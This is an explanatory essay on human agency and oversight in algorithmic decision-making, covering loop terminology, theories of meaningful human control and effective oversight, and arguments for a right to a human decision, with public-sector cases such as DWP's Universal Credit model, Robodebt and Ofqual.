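# Human Agency in Algorithmic Decision-Making: What It Means, How Law Defines It, and How Institutions and Culture Change It

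## Algorithmic decisions and the people involved in them

Human agency in algorithmic decision-making is people's capacity to shape, for their own reasons, the decisions that computer systems make or help make about individuals. These systems now help decide who receives a welfare benefit, a loan, a job interview or bail. Legislators in many countries have responded by requiring that a person be involved in the decision. They have found it harder to specify what that person must do, because someone can be present at every step and still have no influence on the outcome.

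An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or shapes through a score, flag or recommendation. The system need not use artificial intelligence. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, includes both programs that follow fixed rules and programs that learn from data. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the federal directive covers systems that replace an officer's judgement and systems that only assist it, for instance by showing the officer a score or a summary.

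### Three arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a fully automated decision, which takes effect without any person assessing the case. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) gives the automatic approval of online travel-insurance applications as a comparatively low-risk example in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020). People still act in such a process, but earlier, when they write the rules or choose the data.

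In other cases, the system recommends and a person decides. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports that they frequently followed the tool. They may have done so because they judged its recommendations sound, so this alone does not show that they had stopped thinking. But it shows why lawyers look for meaningful human involvement, which means that a person took enough part in the decision for it not to count as fully automated.

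In the remaining arrangement, the system selects which cases a person decides. This is easy to overlook because a person does decide every case that reaches them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses such a system for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. New claimants can ask for an advance before their first payment, and DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* assesses the risk of each request before any money goes out. The model is a machine-learning classifier, a program that has learned from past cases to sort new ones. According to the legal magazine Counsel, it gives each claimant a risk score, and staff review claimants who score above a threshold.

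DWP provided 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. Civil Service World reported in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the department told MPs that, over three years, its agents had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests that the model had identified. The override rate, the share of an algorithm's outputs that reviewers change or reject, cannot be calculated from that number alone because it also depends on how many flagged requests the agents approved.

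This model decides without a caseworker which requests skip manual review. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, a trade-press account of a report by the public spending auditor, says that a caseworker reviews each flagged claim by hand and that there is no automated decision-making. That is correct for refusals, but DWP lists the timeliness of payment for referred requests among the model's effects on claimants, and a delay matters to someone who asked for the money to cover a bill.

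### In, on and over the loop

Engineers, lawyers and officials usually describe the human role in algorithmic decisions in terms of a loop. A person is *in the loop* if the process cannot produce a decision unless they act. A person is *on the loop* if the process runs by itself while they watch it and can stop it or change its output. A person is *over the loop* if they set the process's objectives and limits and review its results in aggregate, but do not handle individual cases.

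The first two definitions follow *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. For example, when a system proposes to stop someone's benefit, the officer is a gate if the payment stops only once the officer approves, and a switch if it stops automatically unless the officer objects within an hour. The screen may look the same in both cases, but if the officer does nothing, the payments continue in the first case and stop in the second.

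The PDPC uses "over the loop" as another name for "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can take control when the model encounters something unexpected. Baum and Laux would also classify weekly audits, or limits fixed in advance, as "on the loop". A separate term is still useful for people who do only this kind of work, because someone who reads weekly totals can improve later decisions but cannot stop a wrong one before it takes effect.

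These terms describe a person's position in a process, and one person can hold several positions. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that changes lanes only if the driver confirms, but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. Similarly, a DWP agent is in the loop for the requests that the model flags and may have no part in handling the others.

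Being in the loop also doesn't guarantee that a person contributes to the decision. The PDPC describes oversight in the loop as "active and involved", with the human in full control. Baum and Laux also count a clerk who signs everything as in the loop, provided that nothing takes effect without the signature. Their definition is more useful because it leaves open whether the person adds anything or formally decides but in fact only approves the output, which the researcher Ben Wagner calls quasi-automation. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "human in the loop" gives the decision systems now in use an appearance of safety that it cannot support, much as "greenwashing" makes polluters look better than they are. This criticism is fair wherever the phrase is used instead of explaining what the person does.

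### Four parties

At least four parties have a stake in an algorithmic decision, although the phrase "the human in the loop" suggests only one person. The reviewer confirms, changes or reverses the algorithm's output. The affected person is the one the decision is about. The third party consists of the developers who build the system and the managers who buy it, set its threshold and decide how many staff will check it. The fourth is the public, which authorises all of this through elections, legislation and parliamentary scrutiny.

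*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) makes a coarser distinction between a practical decision-maker, who settles each case, and a strategic one, who oversees the system's development and use. The strategic group includes politicians, regulators and other actors in society. Splitting the strategic group helps because the managers who commission a system and the voters who pay for it may want different things, and the managers know far more about it.

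Commissioners can decide a lot before any case arises. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades based on each school's past results. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, the EDPS notes, and an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The public's influence is slower and more general. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning, and the department then committed to publishing analysis of bias in its automated systems, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. Through the committee, the public gained some influence over the system but not over any particular claim.

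A measure that gives one party more agency can therefore leave another's unchanged. If a reviewer gets twice as long for each file, a claimant who never hears of the flag still cannot respond to it. Giving the claimant a right of appeal to a tribunal does not change the reviewer's working day. One party's gain can even reduce another's agency. For example, an official who is free to waive a rule that parliament enacted takes some control from the public.

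An experiment on loan decisions illustrates how the reviewer's position differs from the applicant's. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 participants descriptions of a fictional approval process for a holiday or home loan. The descriptions varied in whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a right to contest the outcome. Explanations raised participants' ratings of how fairly the process informed applicants, and the right to contest raised their ratings of the procedure's fairness. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating. They measured how fair the described process seemed, not what people could do in it, and failing to detect an effect does not prove that there is none. Still, the result is consistent with the position of an applicant who gains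 no say in the decision when the lender adds a human reviewer.

An appeal may not be enough either. In an exploratory analysis of the same data, Yurrita and colleagues found that participants could rate their voice and their influence on the outcome poorly even when the process included an appeal. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) found that affected people need help making sense of the decision, support in contesting it, and clarity about who is responsible. Giving a reviewer the power to override the system meets none of these needs.

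### A benefits office with four minutes a file

In a hypothetical benefits office, a model scores incoming claims and flags some as likely fraud. One officer confirms or reverses each flag. A confirmed flag stops the claim, and a reversed one lets it through. The officer gets 120 files in an eight-hour day, which allows four minutes per file if the officer takes no lunch break.

The officer can read the file, consider the flag and reverse it. A flagged claim stops only if the officer acts, so the officer is in the loop. The officer can also phone a claimant, but this leaves less time for other files. If six files a day take twenty minutes each, the remaining 360 minutes allow a little over three minutes for each of the other 114. The officer cannot see the claims that the model did not flag, change the threshold or reduce the daily quota.

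The claimant can fill in the form, attach documents and challenge a refusal, but isn't told about the flag. A claimant whose income looks odd because an employer paid two months' wages at once therefore has no reason to explain this before the officer decides, unless theirs is one of the six files that get a phone call.

The model's designers and the managers who commissioned it choose the data, the threshold, what appears on the officer's screen, and the figure of 120. If a higher threshold halved the number of flags, the same officer would have eight minutes a file, but more fraudulent claims would probably go through unflagged. Managers also decide whether to have an officer at all. The PDPC advises organisations to set the level of human involvement based mainly on the probability and severity of harm from a decision, which leaves that judgement with the organisation. The designers and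 managers cannot assess a particular claimant, since they never open the file.

The public, through its representatives, can change who is entitled to the benefit, pay for a second officer, order an inquiry or ban the model. It cannot correct an individual claim, and it has little basis for judging the model because the office publishes nothing about it.

### Institution and culture

Suppose the officer hardly ever reverses a flag. The model may simply be accurate. If it is not, the explanation may lie in institutions, meaning the rules, organisations and incentives within which people act. The quota, an appraisal that counts closed files, or a manager who wants written reasons for reversals but not for confirmations could discourage reversals. Or the explanation may lie in culture, meaning the understandings and practices that a group shares. Officers might all assume that a good official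 treats every file alike, or that reversing a colleague's finding insults the colleague.

Officials may rarely reverse an algorithm's flags because a quota leaves them little time, or because of what they believe they owe a stranger. The behaviour looks the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A ministry can change a quota with a memo, but not officials' beliefs. Comparisons between countries go wrong when they confuse the two causes. If officers in one country reverse more flags than officers in another, but have ten minutes per file instead of four, the difference is not yet evidence about culture, because the extra time could explain it.

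Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they were hindered by heavy workloads, too little training and unclear guidelines. In some places, local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. These obstacles are all institutional, and Polish culture isn't needed to explain how they would keep advisers from intervening.

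Everyday usage doesn't clearly separate institutions from culture. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported, in order to recover overpayments. Staff were supposed to check the resulting debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. The EDPS says these conditions fostered a "culture". By the definitions above, the targets are an institution. If staff came to share a habit of not questioning notices, that habit would be cultural, and it might outlast the targets that produced it.

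The case of the officer with 120 files a day raises three questions. What would the officer need, beyond a place in the process, for that role to count as agency? Does the officer still have that agency when a machine does most of the work and is usually right? And when the same legal requirement has different results in two countries, is that because their institutions differ or because people there mean different things by agency?

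## What makes a reviewer's agency meaningful

The officer with 120 files a day can reverse any flag, so the office could truthfully report that a human makes every decision to stop a claim. It is harder to say whether the officer has agency, partly because writers on human review use "agency", "autonomy", "discretion", "control" and "oversight" almost interchangeably, even though a reviewer can have one and lack another.

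### Agency and its neighbours

Agency is the capacity to act for reasons. The officer exercises it when they reverse a flag because a payslip shows that an employer paid two months' wages at once. They don't exercise it when they click "confirm" out of habit, even if confirming is correct. An officer who confirms a flag to finish sooner does act for a reason, but one unrelated to the claim. A reviewer's agency is therefore meaningful only if their reasons bear on the claim.

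*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides autonomy, or self-government, into competence and authenticity. Competence includes capacities such as planning and self-control, and authenticity means that a person's values are their own, undistorted by outside influence. The paper adds that someone can lose autonomy in one area of work and keep it everywhere else. Suppose the officer's screen shows irregular incomes in red, and after a year the officer regards irregular income as a sign of dishonesty. The officer still has agency, because they have a reason for each decision, but they have lost some autonomy, because the screen's designer gave them that reason without their noticing.

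Discretion is the freedom that rules leave an official to choose between lawful outcomes in a particular case. If the law excludes everyone with savings above a fixed limit, an officer who checks a bank statement has no discretion, but can still exercise agency, for example by noticing that the model counted the same account twice. Conversely, if the law allows officers to waive a repayment in cases of hardship but the file contains nothing about hardship, they have discretion that they cannot use.

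For control, *What does “Meaningful Human Control” mean* uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition: A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. By this definition, the officer controls the outcome of a flagged claim but not the threshold for flags. Control doesn't require good reasons, since someone who decides by tossing a coin still has it. An officer who writes a convincing memo about a faulty flag acts for good reasons, but has no control if nobody in the office reads memos.

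*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. An auditor who reads weekly totals and can suspend the model takes part in oversight, but has no discretion over any individual claim.

### Wagner's seven criteria

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, examined how to recognise quasi-automation, in which the person in the loop only rubber-stamps decisions. In two of the three kinds of work he looked at, people had little time to step in. According to research he cites, drivers of partly self-driving cars need around 10 seconds to take back basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately, so they can't prevent a crash five seconds away. Facebook's content moderators often had a few seconds for each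 post.

Wagner's remaining example is police officers who search air passengers on an algorithm's suggestion. The EU's border agency estimated that a border guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner doubts that officers would get much longer to assess an algorithm's output. The police also use the searches to find out whether the algorithm works, which gives officers another reason to carry out every search it suggests. Wagner's evidence comes partly from conversations with people who know these systems, so it is weaker than a count of what officers did.

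From these examples he derives seven criteria:

1. Time: the less time the person has for the task, the more likely it is that the process is quasi-automated.
2. Qualification: the same is true the less qualified the person is for the task.
3. Liability: the more legal liability the person bears for a failure, the more likely it is that they are there to take the blame.
4. Support: psychological and other help with demanding work counts against quasi-automation.
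5. Adaptation: the more the person has to adapt to the system, instead of the system serving the person, the more quasi-automated the process is.
6. Access to information: the person must have all the information relevant to a correct decision.
7. Agency: the person needs the authority to change the decision and "should actually do so on a regular basis".

Wagner accepts that people with more power over a decision should bear more liability. He includes liability as a criterion because he is worried about people who have heavy liability but very little time or information. Surgeons also bear heavy liability, and that doesn't make an operation quasi-automated, so this criterion is only useful in combination with the others. Wagner also sets no thresholds and doesn't weight the criteria, so two inspectors could apply them to the same benefits office and disagree about whether four minutes is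 too short.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, start from weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. They assess the whole system, including the people in it, whereas Wagner assesses the reviewer's position.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A process responds to reasons if, in a broad enough range of circumstances, a strong reason to act differently would have led the person to act differently. Someone with agoraphobia may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside, so the process behind their behavior doesn't respond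 to that reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that somebody else installed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and turn the theory's two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant facts or the relevant human reasons changed. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which uses conditional statements about what would have happened. For a model that is supposed to flag undeclared income, the conditions are:

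- If the claimant had no undeclared income, the system would not flag the claim.
- If the claimant had undeclared income, the system would flag the claim.

No real system meets these conditions every time, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for a threshold of reasonable reliability. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It got good results by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A fraud model could have a good record for a similarly bad reason if most of the fraud in its training data involved irregular pay. It would then flag an honest worker whose employer paid late.

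The system must also track people's moral reasons. For example, if parliament decided that late wages should no longer count against a claimant, a system that tracked parliament's reasons would stop flagging late wages. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow these reasons to belong to designers, legislators or policymakers instead of the reviewer, and the reasons can be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over the weapon, which is why the commander is guilty.

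Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who meets two requirements. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that other people may legitimately hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody meets both requirements, so there is a gap in responsibility. The benefits office would have the same gap if the designers knew that the model misreads late wages and expected the officer to notice, while the officer assumed that the model had already checked the wages.

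### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be mainly reducing risk. A person can reliably avert a risk if they have an action that would avert it, know when to take it, are able to take it, and want to. These four conditions are individually necessary and jointly sufficient for effective oversight.

A person has causal power if they can make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. In the benefits office, a "reverse" button would be a pseudo-option if a supervisor routinely cancelled the reversals.

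Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including the system's state, the risks, the available interventions and their likely effects. The knowledge doesn't have to be complete.

Self-control means the person can decide on any available course of action and follow through with it. People may lack self-control if they are severely sleep-deprived, or if their monitoring job is so dull that no normal person could stay attentive.

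An overseer has fitting intentions for the role when they want to reduce risks and give proper weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This person may have all the power, knowledge and self-control the job requires but still lack fitting intentions.

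They argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the context. This makes the account flexible, but it also depends heavily on words like "sufficient" and "fitting", which an office can't use to work out how many minutes a file needs.

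The account is more informative about why oversight fails. Time pressure can reduce epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, if the chance to override passes before anyone could act. Seeing a high risk score first can make a reviewer notice mainly the facts that fit it. Accountability may make reviewers more careful, but a reviewer who has to file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of the reviewer's job. It argues that designers may be unable to stop a reviewer with bad intentions, but that satisfying and motivating work could make good intentions more likely.

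All three accounts hold that being present is not enough and that somebody must understand what the system does. Wagner, like Sterz and colleagues, requires that person to be the reviewer, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would accept a designer or a manager. Sterz and colleagues are alone in making the person's motives a separate condition, and only Wagner requires the person to use their power regularly.

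### Four reviewers

By Wagner's criteria, the officer who confirms every flag at four minutes a file looks like a case of quasi-automation, because the officer has little time, can't see the claimant's explanation and never disagrees. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the officer has causal power, because a reversal would take effect, but lacks epistemic access. The second diagnosis is more useful to a manager because it points to a remedy. Giving the officer time to phone claimants about irregular pay would help, but giving the officer more authority to reverse flags would not.

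Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would ask whether the claim would have gone through if the odd income had an innocent explanation. If neither the model nor the officer would have picked up the explanation, the system fails to track what matters in such claims. If the model would have picked it up, the system might pass their test even if the officer contributed nothing. That may be the right verdict on the system, but it means meaningful human control over a system doesn't guarantee its reviewer any agency.

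Four minutes is sometimes enough. If a flag means that two claims share a bank account, the officer can check this in one minute, and may confirm every such flag because they are all correct.

A reviewer's agency can't consist of how often they reverse the model's flags, because that number depends on the model as well as the reviewer. Suppose an expert has as much time as they want, reads every file, and reverses two or three flags in a thousand because the model is very accurate. Wagner writes that if a person "only very rarely disagrees" with the machine, their agency is very probably insufficient. But if the office replaced the model with a worse one, the same expert would reverse far more flags without having gained any authority, knowledge or skill.

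A better test is whether the expert would have reversed the flag if the file had given them a reason to. This is the tracking condition, applied to the reviewer alone. Fischer and Ravizza's theory also uses imagined alternatives to find out what the process that actually operated was disposed to do. By this test, the expert has agency in every file, including those where they agree with the flag.

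Regular disagreement, which Wagner demands, therefore shouldn't be a requirement. Requiring it could even do harm, because a reviewer with a quota of reversals would have to reverse some correct flags to meet it. Sterz and colleagues mention people in badly designed jobs who override outputs in order to feel needed. Infrequent disagreement is still a warning sign, and Wagner, who writes only "highly likely", claims no more than that. An office that sees this sign could slip some files with known errors into the pile and count how many the reviewer catches.

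Such a check should also be repeated, because a reviewer who starts the year exercising expert judgment could be approving outputs automatically by the end of it, with the same record of agreement throughout. Sterz and colleagues argue that when a system is usually right, it is rational for people to turn their attention to something else, and that a long period without bad consequences can produce "learned carelessness". Buijsman and colleagues add that AI systems rarely signal when they are failing, so users have little indication of when to question the output instead of relying on it.

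The officer who reverses files at random can disagree with the model as often as a careful officer does. Suppose the model flags 100 claims, 20 of them wrongly, and each officer reverses ten. The careful officer reverses only wrong flags, while the random officer, on average, corrects two wrong flags and undoes eight right ones. The random officer might also satisfy Wagner's other criteria, because a person can have time, training and information without using them.

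On Sterz and colleagues' account, an officer who chooses to act randomly has causal power, epistemic access and self-control but lacks fitting intentions, and so is responsible without being effective. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reach a similar conclusion about someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin, who knows that the method is random and can't blame the coin. The officer's reversals also fail the tracking test, since nothing in the file would have changed them. The officer may have a reason for acting this way, such as satisfying an auditor who expects reversals, but that reason isn't about the claimant. The officer therefore influences the decisions without having meaningful agency in them.

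The last reviewer takes the blame for a failure they could not have prevented. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technological system, despite having had limited control over what the system did.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators inferred its level from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the reactor's core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that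 the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to judging their actions separately from those of the people who designed the control room and the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

The operators had causal power, since leaving the pumps on would have helped, but they lacked epistemic access. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, they were therefore not morally responsible for failing to prevent the meltdown. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would trace the responsibility to people earlier in the chain, as they do when a pilot fails through no fault of their own because an aircraft system is badly designed. They add that a pilot should check beforehand, as far as possible, whether the system will allow them to do their duty. An officer who knew for a year that four minutes was too short may deserve some blame if they said nothing,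 but deserves much less if they complained and were ignored.

*Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, suggests that people notice when they lack a real choice. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than those who had one. The experiment measured how overseers see their own part, whereas Elish is concerned with how newspapers, investigators and courts see it. These outsiders may blame someone who rightly feels that they could have done nothing. An office can make a reviewer liable by naming them in its procedures without giving them any agency.

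### Objections to "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it describes what the people involved are supposed to retain. Wilson and colleagues report that the philosopher Linda Eggert raises three problems with this idea, concerning compliance, responsibility and dignity. Wilson and colleagues see the same problems in civilian AI, including healthcare and finance. The wider literature on weapons contains arguments about each problem and some possible replies.

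The law of armed conflict requires any means of warfare to comply with it. It doesn't explicitly require human control, as Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* points out. Some advocates say human control is necessary for compliance because autonomous weapons can't reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. But human control doesn't ensure compliance, because a commander can deliberately launch an unlawful attack.

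The most promising reply is to defend control as a means to an end, as Sterz and colleagues do when they judge oversight by how well it reduces risk. The drawback is that an office then has no reason to keep a reviewer who adds more errors than they remove. That seems right for compliance, and it means the case for having a reviewer depends on evidence about how reviewers perform.

Human control is supposed to ensure that someone can answer for a failure, but it may only supply someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that their tracing condition requires a person who understands the system, so a scapegoat wouldn't satisfy it. Wood, a researcher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that limits set before a weapon is used can preserve clear responsibility even if no human supervises each attack. Similarly, a benefits manager who tested the model, knew its typical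 errors and chose the threshold could answer for a wrongly stopped claim better than the officer who had four minutes to look at it.

This works only if the manager has that knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including how accurate it is, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how its operators were trained. They doubt that commanders will manage all this just because official procedures require it. There is similar reason to doubt that a manager who bought a model from a vendor understands its errors.

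Dignity is the hardest of the three. Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that it is wrong in principle to let a machine, however advanced, control whether a person lives or dies. Making the machine more accurate doesn't answer this objection. Neither does holding someone further up the chain responsible, because the manager who sets a threshold never considers the individual claimant. An officer who clicks through a case in a hurry hardly considers the claimant either.

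In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) connects meaningful human control with the importance of choice and treats agency as a component of dignity. On this view, one could insist on a reviewer who has a real choice about the particular person. One could also deny that dignity depends on who decides, as long as the decision is accurate, respectful and open to challenge. Wagner, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, and Sterz and colleagues can't settle this disagreement, because defining good human control doesn't establish whether the claimant is entitled to it.

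## Whether people are owed a human decision

A claimant whose benefit stops may object to a program making the decision at all, however much agency the officer had. People design every model, so some human involvement is always present. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) therefore interprets the demand as requiring a person to exercise judgment after the system has classified the particular claimant. By that definition, the benefits office makes a human decision on every flagged claim if four minutes is long enough for the officer to exercise judgment.

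Supporters of a right to a human decision appeal to dignity, individual justice, accountability or participation. These arguments rest on different premises, and some support something other than a human decision.

### Dignity

The argument from dignity has three premises: an institution must treat everyone it deals with as a person, a system acting on a score treats people only as data points, and only another person can recognise someone as a person. If all three are true, the institution owes the people it deals with a human decision.

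Huq connects the starting premise with Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, and with a 2006 ruling of Germany's Constitutional Court. The court struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances, reasoning that the state may not treat people as objects and deprive them of their rights.

Huq objects that people don't reliably treat claimants with more respect than machines do. An official ranking claimants in a hurry is a powerful stranger who examines their failings and may dislike them. An impersonal program might spare them this. Huq mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged.

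A supporter of the right to a human decision can reply that a contemptuous official wrongs the claimant because the official could have recognised them as a person and didn't. On this view, a human decision is necessary for respect but doesn't guarantee it. The reply is coherent, but it weakens the right, since claimants would be entitled to have an official decide their case, but not to that official's attention. Supporters would also have to show that a principle about killing airline passengers applies to stopping someone's benefits.

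### Individual justice

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) examines the idea that each case needs an assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. Binns calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. Applied to the benefits office, the argument has four premises:

1. The office owes each claimant an assessment on the merits of their own case.
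2. A model trained on past claims scores a new claim by generalising from them.
3. The model's data may leave out circumstances that matter in the new case.
4. A person can notice such a circumstance and judge how much it should count.

In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) similarly argues that predictive algorithms in court get their authority from knowledge about populations, whereas the law's picture of a person has been credible because it was based on careful evaluation of that individual.

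One objection is that the office could give the model the missing information. If late wages cause false flags, for example, the office could add a box to the form for reporting them. Huq points out that designers can supply individual evidence to a machine, and that good human judgment also relies on generalisations.

A box on the form works for circumstances that somebody foresaw. But the next claimant's income may look odd because an insurer paid out after a fire, which an officer can understand without having met such a case before. A box also records a fact without settling how much it should count. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too heavily on quantifiable data, and that leaving out the rest changes the decision itself. A benefits office could end up judging whether someone's income is irregular instead of whether they tried to deceive the state.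 But Solove and Matsumi also say that people often review algorithmic output badly, so their argument gives little support to a quick human check of a score.

The demand for individual justice could also apply to the rule instead of the decision-maker. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes three factors for judging whether a data-driven rule respects exceptions: individualisation, uncertainty and harm. An office that applied these factors might let its model approve claims unlike any in its training data, but require a person's judgment before refusing one.

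Binns recognises that it is a problem for the argument if human judgment is applied unevenly. The few claimants the officer has time to phone get something like individual justice, while the rest get a quick look at the file. This difference has nothing to do with the merits of their cases.

### Accountability

When an institution stops someone's income, somebody must be able to answer for it, which means giving reasons, accepting blame and putting mistakes right. A program cannot do these things in the relevant sense, because it has no duties and nothing to lose. The institution should therefore have a person decide the case, since that person can do all three.

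In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) observes that requiring human oversight has become central to efforts to regulate government algorithms. But this requirement may only supply someone to blame, as the operators were blamed for the accident at Three Mile Island. An officer reviewing a claim can report that the model flagged it, but not why the model's designers treated irregular pay as suspicious.

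A supporter can reply that a manager who understands the model should answer instead. This changes the conclusion, because the manager didn't decide the claim and would have to open the file to say why that particular claim failed. Accountability therefore requires someone with knowledge and authority to take up the case when the claimant asks, but it doesn't require a person to have decided every case beforehand.

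### Participation

A person with something important at stake in a decision should be able to speak before it is final. Speaking is pointless unless the decision-maker can understand what the person says and act on it. If a program can't do this, the person needs a human decision-maker.

Huq takes his main example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check, which collected data from the web, wrongly flagged her. No one found the error until "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. The example shows the practical value of participation, since affected people often have information the institution lacks.

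Some writers also value participation when it doesn't change the outcome. Huq quotes the legal scholar T.R.S. Allan, who believes that people exercise moral responsibility as equal citizens by taking part, and that the law's claim to their allegiance depends on this. Huq doubts that existing law protects this interest. Criminal defendants in the United States have a right to choose a lawyer, but the lawyer usually speaks for them. He also suspects that the wish for a human listener may be "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share. A claimant might instead hope that a human would show mercy, but mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it.

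These points count against the view that participation matters because it makes people feel better, but not against Allan's claim, which is about what gives the state authority over a citizen. Huq concedes that he may have no complete response to that claim, and says only that he doesn't find it compelling. Allan's view supports a hearing but doesn't by itself settle who must conduct it. A supporter would have to add that being heard means being understood by someone, and that a program which reads a letter and recalculates a score hasn't understood the sender.

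### Huq's case for a better machine

Huq's most important argument is that, for tasks a person or a machine could do, machines often make fewer mistakes across all claimants. One study he cites estimated that machine-led decisions in domestic-violence cases could cut the rate of repeat offending among released defendants from 20 to 10 per cent. A human check on such a system helps only if reviewers correct more errors than they add.

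Huq doubts that human judgment improves on algorithms. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq also cites research in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. The probation research is better evidence, because a gap between two judges' sentences doesn't show which judge was wrong. Huq also says that disparity alone doesn't prove an arrangement flawed.

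A narrower right might avoid the problem by letting only people whom the model had refused, perhaps by a small margin, ask for a human decision. Huq replies that people it had rightly refused would also ask, and that wealth, knowledge or social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of their cases. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes a hypothetical case in which wealthy parents object to low but correct grades and persuade fallible officials to raise them.

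Suppose the benefits model refuses 100 claims, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group appeals. The reviewer hears 10 wrongly refused claimants and 40 rightly refused ones. If the reviewer reverses 80 per cent of the wrong refusals and 25 per cent of the right ones, this corrects 8 errors but gives benefits to 10 people who aren't entitled to them, so the number of errors rises from 20 to 22. If instead 15 wrongly refused claimants and 20 rightly refused ones appeal, a reviewer with the same reversal rates corrects 12 errors and adds 5, and the total falls to 13.

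Huq's conclusion therefore depends on who appeals, how good the reviewer is, and how one weighs the errors. Huq is right that money paid to someone who isn't entitled to it could have gone to someone in need. But a mistake that takes away a family's only income does more harm than one that costs a ministry money, so a system with 22 errors could be better than one with 20 if fewer of its errors harm families this way.

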